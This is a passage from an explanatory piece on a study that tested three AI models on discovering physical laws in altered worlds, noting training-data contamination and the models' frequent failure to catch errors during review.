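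Such slips show how strongly learned physics can interfere with learning something else. But the models might not do badly on a real open problem, where most of what they know would still be true. Passing in the first world isn't clean evidence of discovery either. Textbooks often summarize Aristotle's mistake as the belief that speed is proportional to force, so the models had probably met the supposedly new law before. Zhang also chose observations that already imply the rule, so the models didn't have to decide what to look at.

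The models did worst at the last stage, review. In every world, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one. A system that searches for new laws without an outside verifier would have to rely on this kind of review. The three models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the pass rates are probably out of date.
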